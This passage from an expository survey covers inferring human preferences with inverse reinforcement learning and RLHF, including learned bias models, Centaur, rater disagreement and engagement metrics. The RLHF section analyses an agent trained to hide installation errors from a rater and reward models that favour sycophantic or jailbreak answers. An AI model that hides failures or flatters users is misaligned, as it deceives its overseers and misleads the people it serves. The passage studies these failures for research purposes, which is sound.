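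### Whether real people resemble the worst case

Few people gain 182 from walking to a café and lose 200 from leaving it, so an observer who gives such extreme rewards a low prior probability will usually be right. Small errors about a person's discounting and beliefs probably do little harm when the observer is studying everyday choices with modest consequences that come soon.

Other ordinary decisions do resemble the worst case. When someone decides whether to save for a pension or finish a degree, the delays are long enough for a small error in the discount factor to compound. Rare disasters combine very large losses with very small probabilities. Suppose a woman would give up at most 5 to avoid a risk that she puts at one in a million. The disaster is then worth −5 million to her. An observer who thinks she put the risk at two in a million will infer −2.5 million, so an error of one in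 a million about her beliefs halves his estimate of how much avoiding the disaster matters to her.

Skalse and Abate conclude that people should use IRL cautiously, examine the rewards it produces and combine it with other sources of data. They also call for methods designed to withstand errors, such as one Viano and colleagues proposed in 2021 to handle errors in the assumed dynamics.

Some later work finds that particular kinds of error do less harm. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* assumes that a person's behaviour in every environment fits a single reward function close to her true one. It shows that the reward she loses by behaving this way grows with the square of the mismatch between the two functions, so halving the mismatch reduces the loss to a quarter. However, this assumption excludes many of the errors that concern Skalse and Abate. For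 example, an observer who assumes the wrong discount factor would usually need a different reward function to explain her behaviour in each environment.

Some model errors also matter less over time. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) simulates someone who learns about four options over 2,000 rounds while an observer infers what she is learning. When the observer misjudged how uncertain she initially was about one option, the errors in his inferences were largest early on and generally shrank as she gained experience.

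More data won't correct an error in how the model links rewards to choices. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that the maximum entropy model still assigns a definite reward function to people who don't fit it, but that function may not be their own. *Supervised Reward Inference* proposes collecting behaviour from tasks where the rewards are known, so that the observer can learn how rewards and behaviour are related instead of assuming it.

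## Learning the model of the person from data

Researchers who write a behavioural model by hand can include only the biases they have thought of. They could instead learn the biases by training a neural network on people's behaviour. But Mindermann and Armstrong proved that we can't separate the behavioural model from the reward function using behaviour alone, so any such method needs a further assumption. We can trust the preferences it infers only as far as we trust that assumption.

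### A network that learns how someone plans

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They used a value iteration network, a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. It runs ten rounds of a calculation much like Bellman's equation, but training sets the details. The network is differentiable, so we can compute how a tiny change to any number in the network or the reward function would affect the predicted behaviour. If we know what someone wanted, we can adjust the network until it reproduces what she did. Once the network describes how she plans, we can hold it fixed and adjust the rewards instead.

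Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. This isn't enough, because someone could be anti-rational in all of them. They therefore tried two methods, each with a further assumption:

- **Known rewards.** The observer knows what she wanted in some tasks. He trains the network on those, freezes it, and infers her rewards in the others.
- **Near-rationality.** The observer knows none of her rewards but assumes she is close to optimal. He first trains the network to imitate an optimal planner on simulated maps, then adjusts the network and the rewards together until they fit her behaviour.

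Shah told Daniel Filan in an interview that a network that starts out optimal probably won't change so much that it becomes anti-rational. He chose this method because it was the first he thought of, and agreed that penalising departures from optimality would probably be easier to control.

Shah and colleagues tested both methods on simulated people moving around 14-by-14 grids, where seven squares carried a reward or penalty. One person was optimal. The other five were a short-sighted planner, a naïve hyperbolic discounter, a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, and two people who were overconfident or underconfident about where a move would take them. Each also had a noisy version who chose by the exponential rule, making twelve in all. The observer had 8,000 demonstrations from each, and the known-reward method used 7,000 of them to train the network.

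To score an inferred reward function, the researchers found the best plan under it and measured how much true reward that plan earned, as a percentage of the maximum. The table averages these scores over the six noise-free people and the six noisy ones.

| Observer's model of the person | Noise-free | Noisy | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to be optimal | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Network trained to be Boltzmann-rational | 75 | 85 | 80 |
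| Network learned from known rewards | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Network learned from a near-rational start | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Network learned with neither assumption | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Exact planner that assumes optimality | 96 | 48 | 72 |

On average, both learning methods did better than both standard assumptions, but much of the gain seems to come from learning how noisy people were. With noise-free people, the network that assumed optimality did as well as the learned ones. With noisy people, the near-rational method did only slightly better than the Boltzmann assumption. With noisy hyperbolic discounters, the known-reward method scored about 99 per cent, compared with about 76 per cent under the Boltzmann assumption, which is the clearest sign that a network had learned a bias.

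Shah and colleagues conclude that replacing an exact planner with a neural network reduces performance more than learning the bias improves it. With every noise-free person, the exact planner did better than either learned network, even though it made no allowance for biases. But it scored only 9 per cent with two of the noisy people. So their conclusion holds when the exact planner's assumption is slightly wrong, but not when it is badly wrong. They also expect the drop in performance to be smaller with better networks. Shah told Filan he thought ten rounds were too few for the network to represent optimal planning exactly.

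These scores may also overstate how accurate the inferred preferences are. A person who heads for the best square and stays there reveals which square it is, whatever her bias, and a helper who knows only that can score nearly the maximum. Shah and colleagues suggest this is why assuming optimality worked so well. A rough model is enough to find someone's favourite square, but the test is a much weaker check on whether the model has correctly inferred how she ranks the other six.

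They also measured how well each method predicted people's actions after the walls on the grid had moved. For the optimal person, the network learned with neither assumption predicted best, getting 72 per cent of actions right, but the rewards it inferred were almost worthless. The exact planner, whose inferred rewards earned 98 per cent of the maximum, predicted worst, at 26 per cent. Several actions were often equally good, which lowers these figures. Even so, anyone choosing a method by its predictions would have picked the one that inferred the worst rewards.

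### Habits and limited planning

Other researchers keep a formula for how people choose and learn only part of it. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, start from the fact that people repeat their mistakes. They give the example of someone who takes a longer route to work four days in a row. If we know that her only goal is a short journey, Boltzmann rationality still predicts that she will probably take the shortest route on the fifth day, because it models each choice as independent of the earlier ones.

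In their model, she chooses a whole policy and then follows it. The probability of a policy $\pi$ is proportional to $e^{\beta J(\pi)}$, where $J(\pi)$ is its expected discounted reward. They multiply this by a prior that favours policies which mostly do the same thing in the same situation. With this prior, the observer learns more from each action about which policy she is following.

Suppose a person can take either of two routes, and there is a 27 per cent chance that she habitually takes the longer one. Whichever habit she has, she keeps to it on 95 per cent of days. After she has taken the longer route four times, the observer puts the probability that she will take it a fifth time at about 95 per cent. A Boltzmann observer would still put it at 27 per cent.

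This also affects how much we can learn about her preferences. Suppose the observer starts out thinking she is equally likely to prefer either route, and she has a 73 per cent chance of being in the habit of taking the one she prefers. After four trips by the same route, he is 73 per cent sure that she prefers it, because all four could come from a single habit of taking the route she likes less. A Boltzmann observer who counts them as four independent choices is 98 per cent sure.

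Laidlaw and Dragan tested their model on records of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup. They could treat the reward in this game as known, and they leave inferring rewards to future work. In three kitchens, Boltzmann rationality predicted people's actions no better than chance. Their model needed no human data in advance and adapted to each player in under three minutes, yet it predicted almost as well as a network trained on other people's games.

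Laidlaw and Dragan argue that if Boltzmann rationality can't explain behaviour when the reward is known, nobody can use it to infer the right reward from behaviour. This is too strong as a general claim, because an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality can still identify the best action whenever it is also the most common one. But some Overcooked players repeated the same poor move each time they returned to a situation, and the observer would mistake that move for a preference. Laidlaw and Dragan's model could still explain it as a habit, although their model also assumes that people are close to optimal overall.

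Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, makes a smaller change by letting $\beta$ vary with the situation, including how tired the person is. But if their rewards are unknown, a low $\beta$ in some situation looks the same as not caring much about the choices they make there.

In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) infer how much planning someone does. In their illustration, a figure in a maze prefers an orange star to a blue one and goes to it when the route is easy to find. When the route is just as long but harder to find, the figure goes to the blue star instead. A Boltzmann observer can't explain the switch, because neither star's value has changed. Jacob and colleagues explain it by a search that stops too early. They use planning procedures that can give an answer whenever they stop, so running one for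 20 steps also gives the answers for every smaller number of steps.

In simulated mazes with five exits, Jacob and colleagues' method predicted 44 per cent of moves correctly, compared with 20 per cent for a Boltzmann model. It recovered the planning budgets almost perfectly, and they suggest that the remaining errors came from wrong estimates of what the exits were worth. A correct budget therefore didn't guarantee correct rewards, even though the observer had been told exactly what kind of search produced the behaviour.

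The gains were much smaller with real people. In chess, the method predicted 44.2 per cent of moves, and the best rival method predicted 43.8 per cent. But the inferred budgets were plausible, rising with the player's strength, the opponent's strength and the time available. Jacob and colleagues could interpret them as amounts of planning because they assumed that every player wanted to win and searched in a particular way. The method would also assign a budget to a player who relied on recognising familiar positions, but that budget might not measure anything she did.

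### Predicting human choices on a large scale

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced Centaur, a learned model of human choice, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, covering about 10.7 million choices by 60,000 participants. They then trained Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, to predict each choice from the instructions and the participant's history in the experiment.

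For participants it hadn't been trained on, Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64 per cent to the choice they made, compared with 57 per cent for models that psychologists had written for each experiment. It also did better than those models in two experiments that weren't in the training data. One changed the story of a familiar game from spaceships to magic carpets, and the other had three options where similar games in the training data had two. Centaur also predicted better than the original Llama in logical reasoning, a subject the team had deliberately left out of the training data.

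However accurate these predictions are, we can't tell from them what people want. Centaur takes text and returns probabilities for choices. It has no separate input for a reward function, so we can't hold the planning fixed and change the reward function, as Shah and colleagues did. If most people in an experiment gamble because they overrate small chances, Centaur learns to predict that they will gamble, but the same prediction would be right if they gambled because they enjoyed it.

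The instructions are the nearest thing to a reward input, since they usually tell participants what to aim for. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) tested Centaur with missing and misleading instructions in four experiments, and argues that its understanding of instructions is fundamentally limited. If so, changing the instructions wouldn't reliably show us how someone with different aims would behave.

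Other critics doubt that Centaur makes its predictions in the way people make choices:

- *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* argues that much of its accuracy comes from patterns in a participant's earlier choices.
- Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found that it predicts well but does poorly when it has to generate behaviour.
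- O'Grady (2025) reported in *Science* that it can recall far more digits than a person can, which would make it a poor guide to mistakes caused by forgetting.
- *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that it proposes no mechanism, and could probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, including data that have nothing to do with people.

The magic-carpet game illustrates the last objection. People choose a carpet or spaceship that usually takes them to a particular place, where they may find treasure. Some plan ahead using what they know about where each one goes, and others repeat a choice that led to treasure last time. Binz and colleagues showed that Centaur's simulated choices reproduce this mix. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) replies that Centaur has no explicit mechanism for evaluating the first choice by looking ahead. A neural network might still look ahead implicitly,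 but we can't conclude that it does just because its choices look planned.

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, answer part of this criticism. They trained fourteen smaller models on the same data and removed parts of the text in 27 experiments. Given only a participant's earlier choices, the models did worse than chance on average, whereas the shortcut explanation implies that they would predict nearly as well as with the full text. They did almost as badly when the researchers kept the text's layout but replaced its details with vague phrases such as "a shape" or "some points". So these models do rely on what participants saw and what happened to them. Removing the instructions, however, reduced the models' advantage over chance by only 16 per cent. The aim may often be clear from the rest of the text, but this result is little evidence that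 the models predict behaviour from what people want.

Oh and Gobet also found that a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match Centaur in the kinds of experiment it had been trained on, but larger models had a clear advantage in eighteen new experiments. All fourteen models trained on human choices beat the best language model without such training in the familiar experiments, but only three did so in the new ones. Training on human choices seems to help these models predict behaviour much more in the kinds of experiment found in the data than in new ones.

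Oh and Gobet suggest using models learned from data to estimate how much of people's behaviour in an experiment is predictable. If a hand-written model does much worse than this estimate, it must be missing something systematic. The comparison can help researchers improve the hand-written model, but they still have to decide whether the missing part is a preference or a bias.

### Explanations in words

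Researchers can also use language models to generate hypotheses about how people decide. Binz and colleagues gave the reasoning language model DeepSeek-R1 data from an experiment in which people chose between two products using four expert ratings. The model generated the hypothesis that people pick the product with more positive ratings and break ties by following the most reliable expert. The team turned this into a formula, which fitted the choices better than any of the three rules in the original study.

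They then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted correctly and the formula did not. In these cases, people had followed a more reliable expert even though the other product had more positive ratings, so the team replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of counting ratings and following reliable experts. The new formula scored 71.7 on a standard measure of fit that penalises extra parameters (lower is better), compared with 181.7 for the old formula and 72.5 for Centaur.

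Researchers can examine this formula much more easily than a network with 70 billion parameters. If people wanted the better product, giving an unreliable expert too much weight was a mistake. But we can't tell from the formula whether they did. Someone might trust a less reliable expert because the two have similar tastes.

Several other projects generate explanations automatically. Oh and Gobet report that Rmus and colleagues had a language model write behavioural models as short computer programs, and that these did at least as well as Centaur. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), language models develop theories from experiments on participants simulated by Centaur, and some of the theories also hold for real people. This could make candidate biases much easier to find. But if Centaur predicts a choice for the wrong reason, a theory based on its choices may contain the same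 error, so tests on real people are essential.

Oh and Gobet also describe a language model, trained by Jian-Qiao Zhu and others, that generates reasoning in words before predicting risky choices. The reasoning improves its predictions, but this doesn't show that the people making the choices had the same thoughts.

People's own speech is more direct evidence. In *Reading Cognition as Decisions Unfold in Words*, Kang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied 400 older adults who described aloud how they would walk round a supermarket to buy the ingredients for a dish. A language model turned each transcript into a series of moves on a map. In the resulting routes, one participant took close to the shortest path, while another, who had mild cognitive impairment, doubled back and left without paying.

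Kang and colleagues assume that everyone has the same reward function, set by the task, and calculate the value of each move from the soft Bellman equation. They then estimate each person's consistency, which plays the role of $\beta$. Separately, they estimate how much effort the person needed from how long she spoke, how much she said, how often she and the assessor took turns, and how long she paused. Two people who choose the same route can therefore get different results if one struggles to describe it.

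To check their method, Kang and colleagues simulated pairs of shoppers who differed in both respects but had similar totals for measures such as speaking time. These totals couldn't distinguish the two kinds of shopper, but the model's estimates separated them almost perfectly. However, the simulated shoppers followed the model's assumptions, so this shows only that the estimates are accurate if those assumptions are true.

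Because the reward function is fixed, the method can't discover what anyone wants. A woman who makes a detour because she enjoys looking at the bread gets the same low score for her choices as one who is lost. The reasons people give for their choices could help researchers distinguish the two. If a woman says she forgot the flour, and we trust her account, she probably made a mistake.

### What tasks with known rewards can establish

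If we know everything someone wants in a task, any systematic difference between her behaviour and the best policy must come from how she decides, so Mindermann and Armstrong's ambiguity disappears for that task. In practice, an experimenter who pays for points knows how the points are awarded, but participants may also want to finish early or avoid boredom. Treating the points as the whole reward function is therefore another normative assumption, although often a reasonable one.

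Money raises a further problem, because £20 may not be worth twice as much to someone as £10. In his interview with Shah, Filan suggests paying people in lottery tickets. According to expected utility theory, a second ticket is worth as much as the first, because each adds the same chance of winning. We then know the relative size of the rewards, but only if we treat any failure to value tickets in proportion to their number as a bias and not a preference.

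Even when the rewards are known, the observer has to decide where else the bias applies. Suppose a woman playing for points pays up to 2 points for a 10 per cent chance of winning 10. The chance is worth 1 point on average, so she acts as if the probability were 20 per cent. At home, she pays up to £50 to insure against a 10 per cent risk of losing something she values. If she has the same bias at home, the loss matters to her as much as losing £250. If she judges the risk correctly there, it matters as much as losing £500. The observer can't tell from the game which is true, and if he wrongly assumes she has the same bias at home, correcting for it will make his estimate worse.

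Shah and colleagues assume that a person has the same bias across tasks. They admit this is a very strong assumption, because people probably use different rules of thumb for different tasks. Shah told Filan that he couldn't formally define "the same" planning, because a single planner could contain one rule for one map and a completely different rule for another. He relied instead on the tendency of neural networks to learn simple patterns.

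A learned bias is more likely to hold elsewhere if its cause is also present there. In Jacob and colleagues' chess data, players planned more when they had more time, so a planning budget learned from fast games would be wrong for slow ones. A rule for how the budget depends on the time available is more likely to carry over. The observer also needs to see how people behave when they want different things. Everyone in the chess data was assumed to want to win, so the observer can't learn from it how someone who only wanted a draw would play.

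The best check is to use a second task where the reward is also known. The observer learns the bias in the first task, infers the reward in the second as if he didn't know it, and compares his answer with the true reward. A good result is more informative the closer the second task is to the decisions he cares about.

Centaur's training data can't provide this check for individuals, because nobody appears in more than one experiment. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) begins to fill this gap with about 265,000 usable decisions by people who each took part in several tasks. It compares predictions based on a person's choices in the same task with predictions based on her choices in a different one. But someone can be consistent across tasks because she has the same tastes or the same bias in each, and researchers can't tell which from better predictions alone. They also need to know what she wanted in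 each task.

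## Inferring preferences from ratings, comparisons and clicks

Chatbots and social media feeds are probably the most widely used products that depend on inferred preferences. Developers train chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude partly on people's judgements of which of two answers is better, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Social media companies choose posts by predicting what people will reply to, share or linger over. Both methods require an assumption about how people's preferences produce their judgements or behaviour.

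### A comparison is a choice

In RLHF, a rater reads a prompt and two answers, A and B, and says which is better. Her verdict is an action, so we can model it like any other choice. If the answers are worth $R_A$ and $R_B$ to her and she is Boltzmann-rational, she picks A with probability $1/(1 + e^{-\beta(R_A - R_B)})$, which is the Bradley–Terry formula again.

Developers usually set $\beta$ to 1 and train a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. They adjust the network to maximise the probability that the formula gives to the raters' verdicts. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

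A reward model therefore relies on a model of how raters behave. It assumes that they know what they are judging, that they all want the same thing, and that how often they make a mistake depends only on the difference in reward. If these assumptions hold, unlimited comparisons between whole courses of events determine each one's total reward up to an added constant, which is enough to find the best policy (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024, *When Your AIs Deceive You*).

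### Raters who see only part of what happened

Lang and colleagues then consider raters who don't see everything. In their example, an AI agent has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a program that needs the driver, and the rater sees only a log. The agent can install CUDA normally, so that any error appears in the log, or add a command that hides error messages.

Suppose the driver is worth 1 to the rater, a working copy of CUDA is worth another 10, a failed installation costs 5, and hiding the failure costs 1 more. If the installation fails and the agent hides the error, the log shows only that the driver works. It would look the same if the agent had stopped after installing the driver. The rater thinks these two explanations are equally likely, so she values what she sees at

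$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (1 - 5 - 1) = -2.$$

The true value of the hidden failure is −5. A failure the agent reports openly is worth −4, so with $\beta = 1$ she prefers the hidden failure to the open one 88 per cent of the time. If she knew what had happened, she would prefer the hidden failure only 27 per cent of the time.

If CUDA installs successfully half the time, the agent's options have these average values:

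| Agent's policy | True value | Value as the rater sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 |
| Install CUDA, show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 |

An algorithm that assumes the rater saw everything will train the agent to hide errors, unless the rater is more than 83 per cent sure that a log with no error messages means a hidden failure.

A rater's suspicion can also do harm. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10 per cent of the time, so the best policy is to stop after the driver. A rater who is 90 per cent sure that silence means a hidden failure values the log from stopping there at −4.4. An open attempt to install CUDA is worth −2.5 on average, so training favours an attempt that fails 90 per cent of the time. Lang and colleagues call the first problem deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. They prove that, if each situation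 always produces the same log, at least one of the two occurs whenever training on such feedback favours a suboptimal policy over an optimal one.

Lang and colleagues also gave the algorithm the rater's actual beliefs about what each log means. In four simulated tests, the usual method never found the best policy, while the corrected method found it in three. In the example with the 50 per cent success rate, the corrected method still produced a policy that hid errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent used the command that hides errors, so the rater's choices determine only an average of the rewards for the two cases. The algorithm could therefore give a very high reward to success with the command and a low one to success without it, and still fit her choices perfectly. Lang and colleagues attributed one of the three successes to luck, because that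 test left a similar ambiguity.

When the rater's choices determine the total rewards, a small enough error in the model of her beliefs provably causes at most a proportional error in the inferred rewards. A rough model of her beliefs can therefore be enough, though the error may be multiplied by a large number if her recorded choices barely distinguish one outcome from another. The proof also assumes that she is Boltzmann-rational given her beliefs.

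### Raters who want different things

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies what happens when the data omit something that affects raters' choices. Its example is an imagined chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Eighty per cent of the chatbot's users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college.

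Suppose this information is worth 10 to a low-income student and −1 to a high-income one. Its average value is

$$0.2 \times 10 + 0.8 \times (-1) = 1.2,$$

so including it is better on average. With $\beta = 1$, low-income students almost always choose the answer that includes it, and high-income students choose it 27 per cent of the time. Together they choose it in about 42 per cent of comparisons, so the reward model values it at about −0.34. Every student follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, but the inferred reward has the wrong sign because the formula doesn't describe the mixture.

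*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) notes that many repeated comparisons from one person would show how strongly she prefers each answer. But developers may have only one comparison from each user and no labels showing which users are alike, in which case they can't estimate a separate reward function for each group of similar users.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, if developers compare all pairs of answers equally often, the reward model ranks the answers by their Borda count. This is a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer A to B and B to C, while 40 per cent prefer B to C and C to A, and nobody makes mistakes. The scores are:

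| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B comes first, although most raters prefer A to B and most prefer A to C. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a known weakness of the Borda count. B may be a reasonable compromise, since a large minority like A least. But the developers probably didn't choose this voting rule deliberately, and the result depends on which answers they happened to include. Without C, A would win. The majority could also make A win by pretending to like B least.

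Combining different raters doesn't always distort the ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the reward model ranks answers by their average value if the hidden differences affect every answer independently and in the same way, with a reasonably ordinary distribution. Random changes in mood might meet this condition, but differences in income don't, because they matter far more for some answers than for others. No method that uses only such comparisons can recover the ranking by average value in every case.

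The hidden difference can also be in the instructions given to raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which raters judged half the comparisons by which answer was more helpful and half by which was less harmful. They tested reward models on "jailbreaks", prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained on both halves scored the harmful answer higher for 25 per cent of these prompts, while a model trained only on the harmlessness half did so for 4 per cent. They then trained a model to estimate a range of possible rewards for each answer and scored answers by the bottom of that range. This reduced the figure to 13 per cent, because helpful but harmful answers have a wide range, so they score lower.

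Expert raters can disagree just as much. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) studied experts who rated AI answers about mental health. On one factor, boundaries, a standard measure of agreement was only 0.087, which roughly means differences between the answers explained less than a tenth of the variation in ratings. The experts disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Averaging their ratings may give a label that none of them agrees with.

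### How much a wrong model of raters matters

To measure how much a wrong model of raters distorts the inferred reward function, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, 2025) taught people a reward function. Participants learned a delivery game in which, for example, a vehicle loses a point for every move and gains points for collecting coins and reaching its destination. They then compared pairs of short drives, and an algorithm tried to infer the point values from their choices.

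The usual model assumes that people compare the total points earned in each drive. Another assumes that they compare regret, meaning how far each drive falls short of the best possible driving. Suppose one vehicle spends three moves driving away from its destination and collects two coins worth a point each, while another spends three moves driving towards it. The first drive earns −1 and the second −3. But the first vehicle is now six moves further from its destination than the second, so its drive has a regret of 4. With $\beta = 1$, someone who judges by regret prefers the second drive 98 per cent of the time. An observer who assumes that she compares totals will infer that the second drive earned 4 points more than the first, when it earned 2 fewer.

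Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues kept each model fixed and tried to make people's choices fit it better. In one experiment, some of the 124 participants saw the total points for each drive, some saw its regret, and a control group saw neither. The researchers divided the choices into batches of various sizes, inferred a reward function from each batch, and counted how often it led to near-optimal driving. Showing people the total points made their choices fit the total-points model better. Rewards inferred from those choices also led to near-optimal driving more often than rewards inferred from the control group's choices, except with the largest batches, where the two groups did equally well. Showing people the regret had a similar effect when the algorithm assumed the regret model.

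But a better fit didn't always produce better rewards. In another experiment, the researchers trained ten people to judge by total points and ten to judge by regret. Both groups' choices fitted the intended model better than a control group's did. The rewards inferred from the regret group's choices were also better, but those inferred from the total-points group's choices did comparatively badly. The groups were small, and the game is much simpler than the tasks people give chatbots.

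Training can also magnify a small bias in raters' choices. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study chatbots that agree with users who are wrong. Suppose raters choose an agreeing answer over a correct one 60 per cent of the time. The reward model then scores the agreeing answer $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ higher than the correct one. The paper's idealised version of training multiplies the odds of agreeing by $e^{0.41k}$, where $k$ measures how strongly training favours high rewards. If $k$ is 5, a chatbot that agreed half the time before training agrees 88 per cent of the time afterwards.

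Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the agreeing answers had a higher average reward. Generating several answers and choosing the one with the highest reward made agreement more common on these questions and less common on the rest.

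This experiment shows a fault in the reward models, but not what the original raters were thinking. They may have found agreement more supportive or shared the user's mistake. If they shared it, the reward model has treated a false belief as a preference, like the observer who thought someone enjoyed taking a useless pill.

Other raters may have no settled opinion to infer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed the most inconsistent raters from RLHF data. This reversed the majority's harmfulness verdict for 18.6 per cent of prompts and changed average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. They found that the inconsistency leaned in particular directions, whereas random inconsistency would tend to cancel out. These changes show how much can depend on assuming that every rating expresses a preference. The new verdicts aren't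 necessarily more accurate, since removing raters also changes whose views count.

The crude formula often predicts raters' choices reasonably well. Siththaranjan and colleagues' reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons correctly predicted 73 per cent of new helpfulness comparisons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The model trained on both kinds of comparison still predicted 68 per cent of these, even though it preferred a quarter of the harmful jailbreak answers. Someone who checked only predictive accuracy would hardly notice this problem.

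The formula also suits chatbot ratings better than ratings of the delivery game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that chatbot raters usually judge a single answer, so it makes little difference whether they are thinking about totals or regret. The researchers expect the difference to matter more when people judge longer tasks.

### What clicks say about wants

A company that ranks posts by engagement assumes that people want to see what they click on or spend time on. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) examines what happens if this assumption is false and the company wants to make its users happy.

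In their model, a user has a reflective self and an impulsive self. After each post, the reflective self still wants more with probability $q$, so it wants $1/(1-q)$ posts on average. Each of these posts is worth $v$, but takes time that she could have spent on something worth $W$. Once the reflective self has had enough, the impulsive self may keep her scrolling. It does so with probability $p$ after each post, which adds $p/(1-p)$ posts on average. These extra posts are worth nothing to the reflective self and still cost $W$ each. The average length of a visit and its value to her are therefore

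$$\text{length} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \text{value} = \frac{v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

If the value would be negative, the reflective self keeps her off the platform. The table shows examples with $v = 2$ and $W = 1$.

| Reflective interest $q$ | Impulsive pull $p$ | Posts seen | Value to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
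| 0.9 | 0.909 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The last two rows have the same engagement, but she gets nothing from one visit and a great deal from the other. The length of her visits doesn't show which kind of content the company is offering. If the company keeps making posts harder to resist, her visits get longer until she suddenly stops coming.

In this model, engagement is a good guide to users' preferences when posts have no impulsive pull and the company improves their quality. It can also be a good guide, up to a point, when posts that are harder to resist are also more valuable. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a host who refills whichever bowl is empty. Refilling the salad does no harm, but some guests may wish he would take the potato chips away. The model treats the reflective self's preferences as the real ones, which is a normative assumption of the kind Mindermann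 and Armstrong showed we can't avoid.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared engagement with what people say they want. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement-based algorithm and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They showed the user these tweets in random order and, for each one, asked among other things whether the user wanted to see tweets like it.

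Users rated the algorithm's tweets 0.06 standard deviations higher overall than those in the chronological feed, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological feed's. The algorithm's political tweets also expressed 0.75 standard deviations more anger. Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with the chronological feed. So judging by these ratings, engagement was a good enough guide to improve slightly on showing the latest tweets, but a poor guide to which political tweets users wanted.

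These users were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the study looked at their feeds at single moments. People's survey answers may also differ from what they want, for example if they are embarrassed to admit that they enjoy angry arguments.

Milli and colleagues also built a feed from the ten tweets that each user had rated highest. It contained less anger and less hostility between political groups than the engagement algorithm's feed, mainly because it had fewer tweets from the user's political opponents and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side was about the same. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per user to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm, so a larger selection might have included more civil tweets from opponents that users would have been happy to see.

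## Checking the result and relying less on the model

Someone who has inferred a reward function, whether from routes, ratings or clicks, still has to decide whether to act on it. A good fit to the data isn't enough to settle this. A sensible procedure has six steps:

1. Write down the decision that depends on the reward function, and the options.
2. Test the method on simulated or real people whose rewards the observer already knows.
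3. Predict what the person will do in conditions unlike those in the data, and check.
4. Repeat the inference under every discount factor, set of beliefs and bias that seems plausible, and see whether the best option changes.
5. If it changes, look for evidence that distinguishes between the assumptions that disagree.
6. If doubt remains, make a weaker claim, choose an option that can't go badly wrong, or let the person decide.

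### Known rewards and new conditions

The cheapest test uses simulated people instead of participants. The observer gives them various rewards and biases, generates their behaviour, and checks whether his method recovers the rewards. Success shows only that the method works for the biases he simulated, so he should include some that his model leaves out, as Chan and colleagues did.

The simulated people also have to differ from one another. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues, 2026) simulated people who pay to uncover rewards on a branching tree and then choose a path through it. There were six types of people, who planned one, two or three steps ahead and could remember two or five uncovered rewards. On a tree with two levels, the inference always identified the type with the shortest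 planning and the poorest memory, but across all six types it was right only one time in six, as we would expect if it gave the same answer for everyone. On a tree with five levels, it was right 88 per cent of the time. The study inferred how people plan rather than what they want, but a test of inferred rewards can mislead in the same way if everyone in it wants the same thing.

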